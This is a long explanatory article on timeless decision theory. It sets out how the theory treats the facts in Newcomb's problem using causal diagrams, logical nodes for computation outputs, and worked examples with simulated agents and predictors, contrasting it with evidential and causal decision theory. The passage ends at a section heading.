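# Which facts timeless decision theory uses and which it ignores in Newcomb-style decisions

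## Newcomb's problem and the ways a decision theory can use a fact

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2009 and 2010. Like its older rivals, it ranks an agent's options by what the agent expects to follow from each. The theories differ in which of the agent's beliefs about the situation should change when it moves from considering one option to considering another. Much of the debate has focused on a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem and its variants.

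In Newcomb's problem an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (to "one-box") or take both (to "two-box"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record at this game forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes. The agent knows all of this.

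| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb wanted to test his own ideas with it and said he would take only the opaque box. Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, though he suspected that an adequate solution would go much deeper than his own. He remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is.

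The case for two-boxing is that in each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 more than the upper one. Philosophers call this a dominance argument. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates it with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay better. She signals "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without looking at the signal, and could follow it even if she did not exist. The case for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand.

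### Expected utility

Each camp has a formal theory behind it, and both theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, the agent takes every outcome the act might have, multiplies the outcome's value by its probability, and adds up the results. (For simplicity, let value be proportional to money throughout.)

The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam, where studying makes passing more likely. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His argument has the same form as the dominance argument for two-boxing, and it fails here because it ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if* he studies and the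 probability of passing *if* he doesn't, but "if" can mean two different things.

### Conditioning, intervening and screening off

Causal diagrams make the two meanings precise. A causal diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the standard rules for using them, and Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, introduces those rules with Pearl's example of a slippery pavement:

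- season → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement
- season → sprinkler → wet pavement

The season affects the chances of rain and of the sprinkler being on. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and wet pavement is more likely to be slippery. The probability of one complete description of the day is the product of each variable's probability given the variables with arrows into it. In Yudkowsky's figures, the probability of summer is 25%. Given summer, the probability of no rain is 80%, and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 30%. With no rain and the sprinkler on, the pavement has a 99% chance of being wet, and wet pavement has an 80% chance of being slippery. Multiplying these five probabilities gives a little under 5%.

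Suppose that outside summer the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and it rains on 40% of days. A woman who has lost track of the date gives summer a probability of 25%, and therefore gives rain a probability of 35% (a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 40%).

She looks out of the window and sees the sprinkler running. She should *condition* on this fact, which means revising her probabilities by taking it as known. A running sprinkler is three times as likely in summer as in the rest of the year, so the probability of summer rises from 25% to 50%. Summer days are drier, so the probability of rain falls from 35% to 30%, even though the sprinkler has no effect on the clouds.

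Suppose instead that she switches the sprinkler on herself. She has then *intervened* on the sprinkler node. To work out what follows, she sets that variable to "on", cuts the arrow from the season into it, and recomputes only what depends on it. The pavement is now more likely to be wet and slippery, but the probability of summer stays at 25% and the probability of rain stays at 35%. In the product above, this intervention deletes the 30% and leaves the other factors unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes conditioning as looking only at data from the days when the sprinkler happened to be on, and intervening as replacing whatever mechanism normally controls it.

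Suppose she checks a calendar and learns that it is summer. The probability of rain is now 20%, whether or not she sees the sprinkler running. The season *screens off* the sprinkler from the rain, meaning that once she knows the season, the sprinkler gives her no further evidence about rain. This depends on what else she knows. If she also notices that the pavement is wet, the sprinkler becomes informative again, because if it isn't running, rain is the likely explanation.

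Ordinary English also faintly marks the difference between conditioning and intervening. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses the stock pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. The first is "If Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." Kennedy was certainly shot, so learning that Oswald didn't do it is evidence of another gunman. The second, "If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else would have," is a much stranger claim because it needs a second assassin standing by. To assess it, we keep the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and run events forward.

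### Two formulas, two answers

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by the outcomes to expect on learning that one has done it. Its "if" is conditioning. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by the outcomes it would bring about causally, and its "if" is intervening. Writing P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a, P(o | do(a)) for its probability when the agent intervenes to set the act to a, and u(o) for the value of o:

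EDT: expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | do(a))

An agent who follows EDT conditions on each possible act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 given that the agent one-boxes and 0.1 given that it two-boxes.

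EDT, one-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EDT, two-box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes, because one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

A CDT agent needs a causal diagram before it can calculate anything. In Yudkowsky's version, one arrow runs from the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. to the prediction, and from there to the content of the opaque box. Another runs from the same state of mind to the act at 8 a.m. The act and the content together determine the payoff. The act and the content are correlated because they have a common cause, as sprinkler and rain do. When the agent intervenes on its act, it cuts the arrow from its earlier state of mind to the act, and nothing then connects the act to the box. The agent therefore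 uses the same credence q that the box is full for both options.

CDT, one-box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000 × q

CDT, two-box: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 for every value of q. Yudkowsky's table shows the case q = 0. His CDT agent assumes that the predictor has seen what sort of agent it is dealing with and has left the box empty, so the agent chooses between nothing and $1,000. An agent who thought the box was equally likely to be full or empty (q = 0.5) would compare $500,000 with $501,000 and also take both boxes.

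### What a theory can do with a fact

The two formulas differ in one symbol. Altair (2013) goes further in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, writing a single formula for EDT, CDT and TDT. On this account, the theories differ only in what they do to the causal diagram before calculating probabilities from it, so they can be compared fact by fact.

A decision theory can *hold a fact fixed*, which means the agent gives the fact the same probability under every option. It can also let the fact *vary with the option*, so that the probability the agent gives it depends on the option being considered. A fact can also *make no difference to the comparison*, which means that changing it would leave the gap between the options the same. From here on, ignoring a fact means giving it no weight when comparing the options. An agent can be certain of a fact and still ignore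 it in this sense.

A fact that a decision theory holds fixed may or may not affect the decision. Both EDT and CDT hold fixed the $1,000 in the transparent box, and it matters to both. Without it, a CDT agent would have no reason to prefer two boxes. CDT also holds the content of the opaque box fixed, but q cancels, so whether that box contains the million dollars has no influence on a CDT agent's decision.

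| Fact | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The transparent box holds $1,000 | Fixed, and it matters | Fixed, and it matters |
| What the predictor forecast, and so what the opaque box holds | Varies with the option | Fixed, and it makes no difference |
| The predictor is right 90% of the time | Fixed, and it determines how far the content varies | Fixed, and it makes no difference |
| The predictor acted before the agent | Fixed, and it makes no difference | Fixed, and it is why no arrow runs from act to box |

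To check the last row, suppose the predictor waits, watches the choice through a slightly unreliable camera, and then fills the box with the same 90% accuracy. The EDT calculation is unchanged. A CDT agent's causal graph now has an arrow from its act to the box, so the agent lets the contents vary with its act and one-boxes too. Yudkowsky notes that no decision theorist would disagree about a predictor who fills the box after seeing the choice.

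An EDT agent and a CDT agent can accept all the same facts about the problem: what the predictor's record is, when it filled the box, and that the choice has no physical influence on the prediction. If they watch a stranger two-box, both will bet that the stranger's opaque box is empty. They disagree only about whether supposing "I one-box" should change the probability that their own box is full, and opening the box would not settle that disagreement.

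Some versions of CDT build the division into their formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms separates the factors that an act may influence from those it may not. For each complete specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, the agent works out how well the act would do, letting the other factors respond to the act. The agent then averages the results, weighting each specification by a probability that is the same for every act. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* likewise rates an option by the chance of a good outcome in possible worlds where the agent takes it and where every fact that the decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. Skyrms and Kment both use causal influence to determine which facts to hold fixed. Yudkowsky more or less kept the rest of this method but used a different criterion to choose the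 fixed facts.

### The rule of timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had been writing about Newcomb's problem online for some time when, in 2009, the programmer Wei Dai asked him why he hadn't said earlier what his theory was mainly about. He answered with a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which sums up the theory in one rule: an agent should choose as if it decided what its abstract computation outputs, both in itself and wherever else something runs or simulates the same computation. The 2010 paper develops the idea at book length.

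A computation, here, is a procedure with all its inputs fixed, so that it has exactly one output. An agent that deliberates about the boxes is carrying out one such computation, and a predictor that forecasts the agent well may have worked through the same computation beforehand. TDT rates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision computation had that act as its output. In the notation above:

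TDT: expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | do(this computation outputs a))

TDT still uses the "do" operation. As Arbital describes it, a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act at 8 a.m., whereas a TDT agent intervenes on a node that represents the output of its computation, with arrows to the act and to the prediction. Both then run the rest of the model forward by the same rules. The prediction therefore varies with the TDT agent's option, so the agent can't compare its options one column of the payoff table at a time, with the prediction held fixed, and it one-boxes.

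Drawing the right causal graph is the hard part. The 2009 post already acknowledges that the theory clearly does not fully explain how to build graphs that include the uncertain results of computations, especially when one computation depends on another or reasons about it without simulating it exactly.

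## The unknown output of a known computation

Ordinary causal diagrams lack the node on which a TDT agent intervenes, because their nodes stand for physical variables, such as rain or the contents of a box. Yudkowsky argues that a diagram built only from such nodes gives wrong probabilities even for a pair of pocket calculators, where nobody is making a decision. He begins with a case that physical nodes can handle.

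### Dice in two places

Someone rolls a die, writes down the result and sends sealed copies to two confederates, one in Outer Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each confederate will roll another die and add the result to the number in the envelope. These two rolls are so far apart in space and so close in time that light could not travel from one to the other. The sums are still dependent, because both include the number in the envelopes. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, that number is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. A careless modeller might miss this by drawing a separate diagram for each place and treating the two sums as independent.

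The careless diagram violates the *Markov condition*, which assumes that background influences left out of a causal diagram are independent of one another. Here the same number influences both sums, so it needs its own node, with an arrow to each sum. The diagram then works because the number in the envelopes screens off one sum from the other. With dice, knowing all the physical starting conditions always removes the correlation like this.

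### Two calculators

In the next example, two calculators take the place of the dice. Both will compute 678 × 987 and display the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. An inspector has checked every transistor in both machines and is satisfied that they will multiply correctly. She hasn't done the multiplication herself, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She gives each display a 50% chance of showing 669186.

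The probability that *both* will show 669186 is also 50%, since they will show the same number. A standard diagram, with arrows from the factory that made the calculators to each machine and from each machine to its display, gives 25% instead. The inspector has examined both machines, which in the diagram screens off one display from the other, so she has to multiply 50% by 50%.

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Standard diagram | Correct probability |
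|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show that the difference matters. The inspector might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, or $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168. She should not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both things happen, because they can't both happen. Someone who trusted the standard diagram would value that ticket at $25, and a bookmaker could sell it to him for $20 without ever having to pay out. He would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if either thing happens. That ticket is certain to pay, but he would put the probability at 75% and value it at about $1.58.

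It is tempting to suspect that the diagram has missed some physical link between the machines. Altair closes off this explanation with a version in which Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine out of cords and pegs while, on the other side of the world, Chinese cartographers automate the abacus. Both groups enter 758439 × 990452, and there has been no contact between the two civilisations for thousands of years. Altair nevertheless adds a node c for any physical correlation he might have overlooked, with arrows to the machines' states s₁ and s₂, which in turn have arrows to the outputs o₁ and o₂. The probability of all five together is

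P(c) × P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c) × P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

Adding this up over every value of c, and dividing by the probability of the two states, leaves

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

The hidden correlation is gone, and the outputs are independent again. Merging the two outputs into a single node would not help either, because one of the machines might have a faulty carry mechanism, and then the outputs could differ.

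### The logical node

The machines have a multiplication in common. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for its result, with an arrow to each display:

- factory → calculator in Mongolia → display in Mongolia
- factory → calculator on Neptune → display on Neptune
- result of 678 × 987 → display in Mongolia
- result of 678 × 987 → display on Neptune

The new node is a *logical node*, which stands for the unknown output of a computation. Inspecting the machines does not reveal its value, so the displays remain correlated after the inspection, as they should. Nobody can observe a logical node directly, so the inspector can learn its value only through a physical process she trusts to track it, such as a pocket calculator, a pencil-and-paper calculation or mental arithmetic.

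In other respects the node behaves much as the season did in the sprinkler example. Suppose each machine has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers. If Mongolia shows 669186, the probability that this is the right answer rises from 50% to 99%, and the probability that Neptune shows it too rises to about 98%. If the inspector has already worked out for certain that the answer is 669186, she gives Neptune a 99% chance of showing it, whatever Mongolia shows. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a similar example in which three slightly unreliable calculators compute 123 × 456. If two of them show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat all three as evidence about the correct result.

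A logically omniscient agent, one that knows everything its beliefs imply, would not need the node. After inspecting the machines, it would know what each was going to display, so it would learn nothing about one display from the other. The inspector also has all the information that determines the answer, but, as Yudkowsky puts it, we don't always have "enough computing power to know what we believe." Uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs is usually called *logical uncertainty*, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that modelling it takes a combined theory of logic and probability.

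### Probabilities for arithmetic

Yudkowsky holds that a probability measures somebody's ignorance, and that people can be ignorant of a product just as they can of a die roll. On this view it makes sense to say that 678 × 987 has a 50% chance of being 669186. Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number, but Yudkowsky replies that a die roll already written down in a sealed envelope is fixed too. He adds that he tossed a coin to decide which of two candidate answers to mention first, so even the objector should accept a 50% chance that the first one mentioned is correct.

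His stronger reply is that people have to make decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Someone might have to choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the sum takes the first option. The product is 669186, so they would be shot, but it was still the better choice given what they knew. Enough choices of this kind would show that people's confidence in the answer behaves like a probability of about 50%.

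Standard probability theory nevertheless doesn't allow that 50%. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a "coherent" probability distribution gives probability one to everything provable in a chosen logical theory. Standard theories of arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that eventually stops, so a coherent reasoner would be certain of the value of 678 × 987 before doing any multiplication. People lack this certainty. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) gives the example of a digit that nobody has computed yet. If all we know is that it is odd, it seems natural to give 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 equal probabilities.

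Yudkowsky does not say how to find such probabilities in general, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being. *Logical Induction* (2016) later proposed a criterion for assigning them well. Roughly, a reasoner that meets the criterion gives high probabilities to statements that a slow process of deduction will eventually prove, long before the proofs are found.

This helps with the 50%, but not with deciding which arrows to draw between mathematical facts, and Yudkowsky doubts that causal diagrams suit that task. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, someone who knows A can usually still learn something about D by observing B. But if A *implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, someone who knows A already has everything needed to prove D, so B adds nothing. He calls an efficient way of mixing the two kinds of uncertainty "innovation beyond the scope of this essay", and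 mostly considers cases where several physical processes carry out the same computation.

### Computations, algorithms and causes

The node has to stand for a computation, not an algorithm. An algorithm, in the programmer's sense, is a template. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, and its output depends on X and on the number it receives. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a computation, 678 × 987. If the node stood for multiplication in general, a calculator computing 678 × 987 and another computing 678 × 988 would share it, and the diagram would wrongly imply that their displays will match.

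In the repaired diagram, the node Yudkowsky calls the "Platonic output" describes *our uncertainty* about the displays, which follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about physical causes. He warns against reading the diagram literally, as if a mathematical fact reached into the physical world and lit up a screen, and he doesn't claim that computations exist in a realm of their own. He notes that calculators don't appear in fundamental physics either, yet a diagram with a node labelled "calculator" can still make good predictions. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which restates and develops the approach, introduces a separate term to avoid the confusion. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function, and ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this relation.

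### The agent's own decision as an output

Predicting the calculators requires a logical node, whichever decision theory one favours. In the second step towards TDT, the agent represents its own decision as the output of a computation. Before this, Yudkowsky defends the more modest idea that a diagram should show decisions as having causes.

People rely on the fact that choices have causes whenever they predict one another. A passer-by is more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill, and a starving man in the desert will almost certainly accept a steak and a glass of water. A node in a causal diagram can have causes even if no arrows lead into it, so a choice can still have causes after an intervention cuts the arrows into its node. In the pavement diagram, for example, no arrows lead into the season, but seasons have causes. The missing arrows mean only that those causes are independent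 of the other background influences in the diagram.

Human decisions often aren't independent in this way. Suppose a woman wants to confirm by experiment that wetting the pavement has no effect on the chance of rain. If she pours the water whenever she feels like it, she will probably wait for the rain to stop, and her results will show a correlation that the water didn't cause. She would do better to decide by tossing a coin. For the same reason, medical researchers use coins or pseudo-random programs to assign patients to treatments instead of letting doctors choose, a rule that makes sense only if doctors' choices have causes. Yudkowsky argues that the researchers need independence, and that randomness is only a means to it. Even a perfectly random series of tosses would be useless if an earlier trial had already used the same series on the same patients.

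This does not yet distinguish TDT from CDT, because the CDT diagram of Newcomb's problem already shows the agent's earlier state of mind as a cause of both the act and the prediction. Suppose the agent has examined that state of mind completely and still doesn't know what it will decide. By the standard rules, its act and the prediction should now be independent, just as the two displays should have been. In a 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that if they remain correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common ancestor that the agent has not observed. He takes this ancestor to be the output of the agent's decision computation, and invites readers to suggest another diagram that fits the same facts. The argument is easiest to follow when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, as it does with Andy, a simulated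 person in the 2010 paper.

The post also explains why an agent that represents its decision in this way should compare the possible outputs by intervening on the logical node. Suppose option 1 is worth 1, option 2 is worth 2, and so on up to option 7, and the agent has already evaluated option 7. It then considers option 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best option available. So if I choose option 6, option 6 must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but it contradicts the fact that option 6 is worth 6. An agent that intervenes never draws this inference, because it holds fixed the values and beliefs that determine the output.

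All but one of the outputs that timeless decision theory considers are logically impossible, since a computation has only one output. Yudkowsky accepts this. Until the inspector does the multiplication, she can coherently ask what she would win if the product were 669168. Likewise, an agent can consider each option until it knows which one it will choose. A confident guess does not count as knowing if further thought might change its mind. It is harder to say what else would be true if a computation had a different output. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that its agents must reason from suppositions that contradict logic. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), interventions on logical variables would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

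## The predictor's past act and the order of events

Andy, the simulated person in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, is easy to analyse because we know exactly how his predictor works. He is either an uploaded human, whose mind runs on a computer, or a member of some species whose minds can be run twice identically. The experimenters control everything he sees and hears. Just after 7 a.m. they copy Andy and his surroundings and run the copy until it chooses between the boxes. If the copy takes only the opaque box, they put $1,000,000 in Andy's opaque box. If the copy takes both, they leave it empty. At 8 a.m. Andy learns from a truthful recording that they have already either filled the box or left it empty, and he presses a button to make his choice. The copy heard the same recording before they had done either.

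Andy presses the button too late to affect the box, as in the original problem. But barring a hardware fault, his copy must make the same choice he does, just as two calculators must give the same answer to 678 × 987. Yudkowsky also uses Andy's case to argue against philosophers who call Newcomb's problem logically impossible, since anyone who could copy and run minds could set it up.

### Andy's calculation

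The diagram of the experiment has these arrows:

- Andy's state at 7 a.m. → copy's choice
- Andy's state at 7 a.m. → Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
- output of Andy's computation → copy's choice
- output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
- copy's choice → content of the opaque box
- content of the opaque box → payoff
- Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → payoff

Andy starts with what he knows about his state at 7 a.m. and holds it fixed. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky includes this step to screen off whatever shaped the agent before it began to decide. Andy's upbringing and education made him the person he is, but once he takes his starting state as known, he learns nothing more about the experiment from them. Yudkowsky says such influences determine *who* makes the decision, and the decision is still up to that person.

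Next, Andy sets the logical node to "one-box" and follows the arrows forward. The copy one-boxes, so the experimenters fill the box, and at 8 a.m. Andy takes it and leaves with $1,000,000. Then he sets the same node to "two-box" and follows the arrows again.

| Node | Output set to "one-box" | Output set to "two-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7 a.m. | As known | As known |
| Copy's choice | One-box | Two-box |
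| Opaque box | Full | Empty |
| Andy's choice at 8 a.m. | One-box | Two-box |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The first column has the higher payoff, so the computation outputs "one-box". It does so in the copy and again in Andy.

Andy can guess what he will choose without using that guess to compare his options. Suppose at 7:59 he thinks he is 60% likely to one-box. He should then think the box is 60% likely to be full, and so should anyone watching him. A CDT agent would use that 60% under both options, but Andy drops it when he sets the node, because under each option the content of the box follows from the output.

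The 2010 paper describes this procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm. Yudkowsky wanted to add some steps related to *ratifiability*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an option should still look best to an agent who has finally decided on it. The paper never supplies the algorithm, so any formula for TDT is a reconstruction. *Ingredients* has a one-line version, which takes the probability that each outcome would follow if "this computation" yielded a given act, "given the rest of the universe". Altair describes the work that has to come before that line. The agent looks for nodes that are results of calculations, groups together those that result from the same calculation, and gives each group a logical node as a parent. One of these logical nodes stands for the agent's own decision process, and the agent intervenes on that one. Writing L for this node and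 K for what the agent knows about its starting state, the two sources together give

TDT: expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | K, do(L = a))

Altair concedes that nobody has an algorithm for deciding where the logical nodes go or what probabilities to assign them. In Andy's case, a human who understood the story drew the diagram.

### What Andy believes but doesn't use

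Andy believes that the prediction came before his choice, that the box is already full or empty, and that no signal from his button can reach it. He would one-box without any of these beliefs. Suppose the experimenters copy him at 7 a.m. as before but don't start the copy until 9, an hour after he has pressed the button, and then fill the box before he can open it. With a matching recording, the same arrows leave the logical node and the table has the same entries. Or suppose they run the copy on Neptune, at a moment when light could not travel between the copy's choice and Andy's. According to relativity, there is then no fact about which choice came first, but Andy's decision doesn't depend on the order.

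TDT ignores whether Andy's act comes before or after the prediction, but the order of other events does matter to him, because physical causes come before their effects and TDT keeps all the ordinary physical arrows. If the experimenters had tossed a coin at 6 a.m., before copying anyone, and filled or emptied the box accordingly, no arrow would run from the copy to the box, and Andy would take both boxes.

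The date of the prediction doesn't matter to a CDT agent either. Wolfgang Spohn, who defends one-boxing in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), notes that the argument for two-boxing requires only that the prediction be causally independent of the act. Putting the prediction in the past just makes that independence vivid. So neither TDT nor CDT gives any weight to the timing itself. They differ over whether the lack of a causal path from the act to the box is a sufficient reason to hold the box's content fixed, as a CDT agent takes it to be.

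Nick Bostrom's "Meta-Newcomb problem" of 2001, which Yudkowsky retells, shows how awkward the CDT position can become when the order of events is in doubt. About half the time, the predictor has already moved. Otherwise it waits, watches the choice, and then puts the million in the opaque box only if the player did not take the transparent one. A second predictor with a perfect record announces that either the player will two-box and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the player will one-box and the first predictor has already moved.

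A CDT agent who expects to two-box should conclude that the predictor is still waiting, which makes one-boxing better. If she therefore expects to one-box, she should conclude that the predictor has already moved, which makes two-boxing better. Yudkowsky observes that an EDT agent takes only the opaque box and gets the million. A TDT agent would do the same, provided that the first predictor forecasts by following the agent's reasoning. Whether the predictor has already moved or is still waiting, outputting "one-box" leads to a full box and outputting "two-box" leads to an empty one, so the agent doesn't need to find out which is the case.

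### Predictors that make mistakes

Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that has no exact copy and instead runs a million versions of Andy in rooms with walls of every colour except green, the colour of the real room. If 999 in every 1,000 take only the opaque box, the predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will do the same, because a sensible person wouldn't base this decision on wall colour. If Andy were less stable, so that tiny changes to his brain or surroundings could flip his choice, the runs might split 70 to 30.

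Yudkowsky represents such a predictor by an arrow from the logical node to the prediction, and attaches a probability to the arrow. Let p be the probability that the prediction matches the output, whichever output it is.

TDT, one-box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000 × p

TDT, two-box: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p

One-boxing is better when the first amount is larger:

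$1,000,000 × p > $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p

$2,000,000 × p > $1,001,000

p > 0.5005

This is the same 50.05% at which an EDT agent switches to one-boxing. At p = 0.999, one-boxing is worth $999,000 and two-boxing is worth $2,000. At p = 0.5, the prediction is no more accurate than a coin toss and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a TDT agent two-boxes, as EDT and CDT agents do.

Andy can't observe p directly, so he has to estimate it from the predictor's record. A high success rate is not enough by itself, because he also needs to know how the predictor has done with two-boxers. Yudkowsky mentions the case in which every past player one-boxed and the predictor was always right. That predictor might put a million dollars in every box. If the box would be full with probability f₁ when Andy outputs "one-box" and f₂ when he outputs "two-box", then one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × f₁ and two-boxing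 is worth $1,000,000 × f₂ + $1,000. One-boxing is better only if f₁ exceeds f₂ by more than 0.001. If the predictor fills every box, then f₁ = f₂ = 1 and Andy should take both boxes.

The same inequality covers an agent who isn't sure how the predictor works. Suppose Andy thinks the predictor follows his reasoning faithfully with probability g, and otherwise fills the box at random, whatever he does. The gap between f₁ and f₂ is then exactly g. With the standard prizes of a million dollars and a thousand, he should one-box if g is more than 0.001, so very little dependence is enough to justify one-boxing. If the random fillings are half and half, a predictor at that threshold is right 50.05% of the time.

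All this assumes that the predictor is accurate because its predictions depend on the players' reasoning. A predictor that relied on a gene, a nationality or a coloured dot on the forehead might be just as accurate without any arrow from the logical node to its prediction.

Yudkowsky defends the arrow's direction by considering a change at each end. If we changed Andy's computation, the predictor would change its prediction, but if we changed the prediction, Andy's computation would stay the same. He also says that leaving the two unconnected would be plainly wrong, since an observer who sees Andy one-box can infer that the box is full. Still, he calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", and he would drop the arrow and look for something better if it ever led an agent to give high probability to something it could know to be improbable. He doesn't believe that his advice in any of the cases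 he discusses depends on the difference between a perfect predictor and a nearly perfect one.

### The dominance argument and the inconsistent cases

The argument for two-boxing needs a principle as well as the payoffs. Written out for Andy, it goes like this:

1. The opaque box is already either full or empty.
2. Andy's choice has no causal effect on which it is.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 more.
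4. If an agent would prefer one option whichever way some fact stands, and the choice cannot causally affect that fact, the agent should take that option.
5. So Andy should two-box.

A TDT agent can agree with the first three steps and must reject the fourth. Yudkowsky's objection is easiest to see if we add the copy's choice to the payoff table:

| | Box full (copy one-boxed) | Box empty (copy two-boxed) |
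|---|---|---|
| Andy one-boxes | Same output, $1,000,000 | Different outputs, $0 |
| Andy two-boxes | Different outputs, $1,001,000 | Same output, $1,000 |

Two of the four cells require a single computation to have one output at 7:30 and another at 8. Comparing the payoffs within either column means comparing one of these cells with a consistent one. In the "full" column, Andy gets the extra $1,000 only if he two-boxes after his exact copy has one-boxed. Yudkowsky says we should no more plan around this possibility than around the possibility that 678 × 987 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

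A TDT agent also considers outputs that its computation doesn't produce, but it doesn't know which ones those are while it deliberates. Andy, however, already knows that he and his copy won't make different choices.

Yudkowsky also sees a more ordinary inconsistency in causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist who has seen the predictor succeed in a thousand games will infer what is in the next player's box from that player's choice. When his own turn comes, he switches to a different diagram, in which nothing connects his choice to the box, and Yudkowsky asks why he should think he is a special case.

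I think the causal theorist can draw a decent answer to the charge of inconsistency from the paper. Suppose an outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses "only the opaque box" on behalf of a committed two-boxer. He gets nothing, just as he expected. If the force presses "both boxes" on behalf of a committed one-boxer, she gets $1,001,000 and sees that two boxes are better than one. The causal theorist claims that this is the proper way to imagine choosing differently. The story contains no contradiction, because the computation has the same output everywhere and only the button press departs from it.

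A TDT agent would predict the same results. When an outside force presses the button, Andy's computation no longer determines his act, so the right calculation cuts the arrow into the act and leaves the box's contents unchanged. The experiment therefore confirms that the button has no effect on the box, which both sides already accepted. It leaves open whether someone who is deciding should think of the alternatives as interruptions of the decision. Yudkowsky proposes a different test, in which the two-boxer himself decides to take one box, "just one time for curiosity". The predictor will have foreseen this, so the two-boxer will find a million dollars. Each side's test comes out in its favor, and Yudkowsky admits that no observation can settle which test is right, because the dispute concerns the results of decisions that nobody made.

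He does find a practical disadvantage in the causal theorist's reasoning. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of 100 past games, and a CDT agent who hasn't yet worked out its own decision gives its box a 63% chance of being full. Suppose also that a third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. The bet looks worth $215 on average (63% of $500, less the stake), so the agent presses the button. The predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, so the agent ends up with $900. A CDT agent can avoid this loss by predicting its own choice first and concluding that the box is empty. But it then has to revise its estimate of what *both* options pay whenever it changes its mind, whereas a TDT agent's estimates stay the same.

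### Setting a different node

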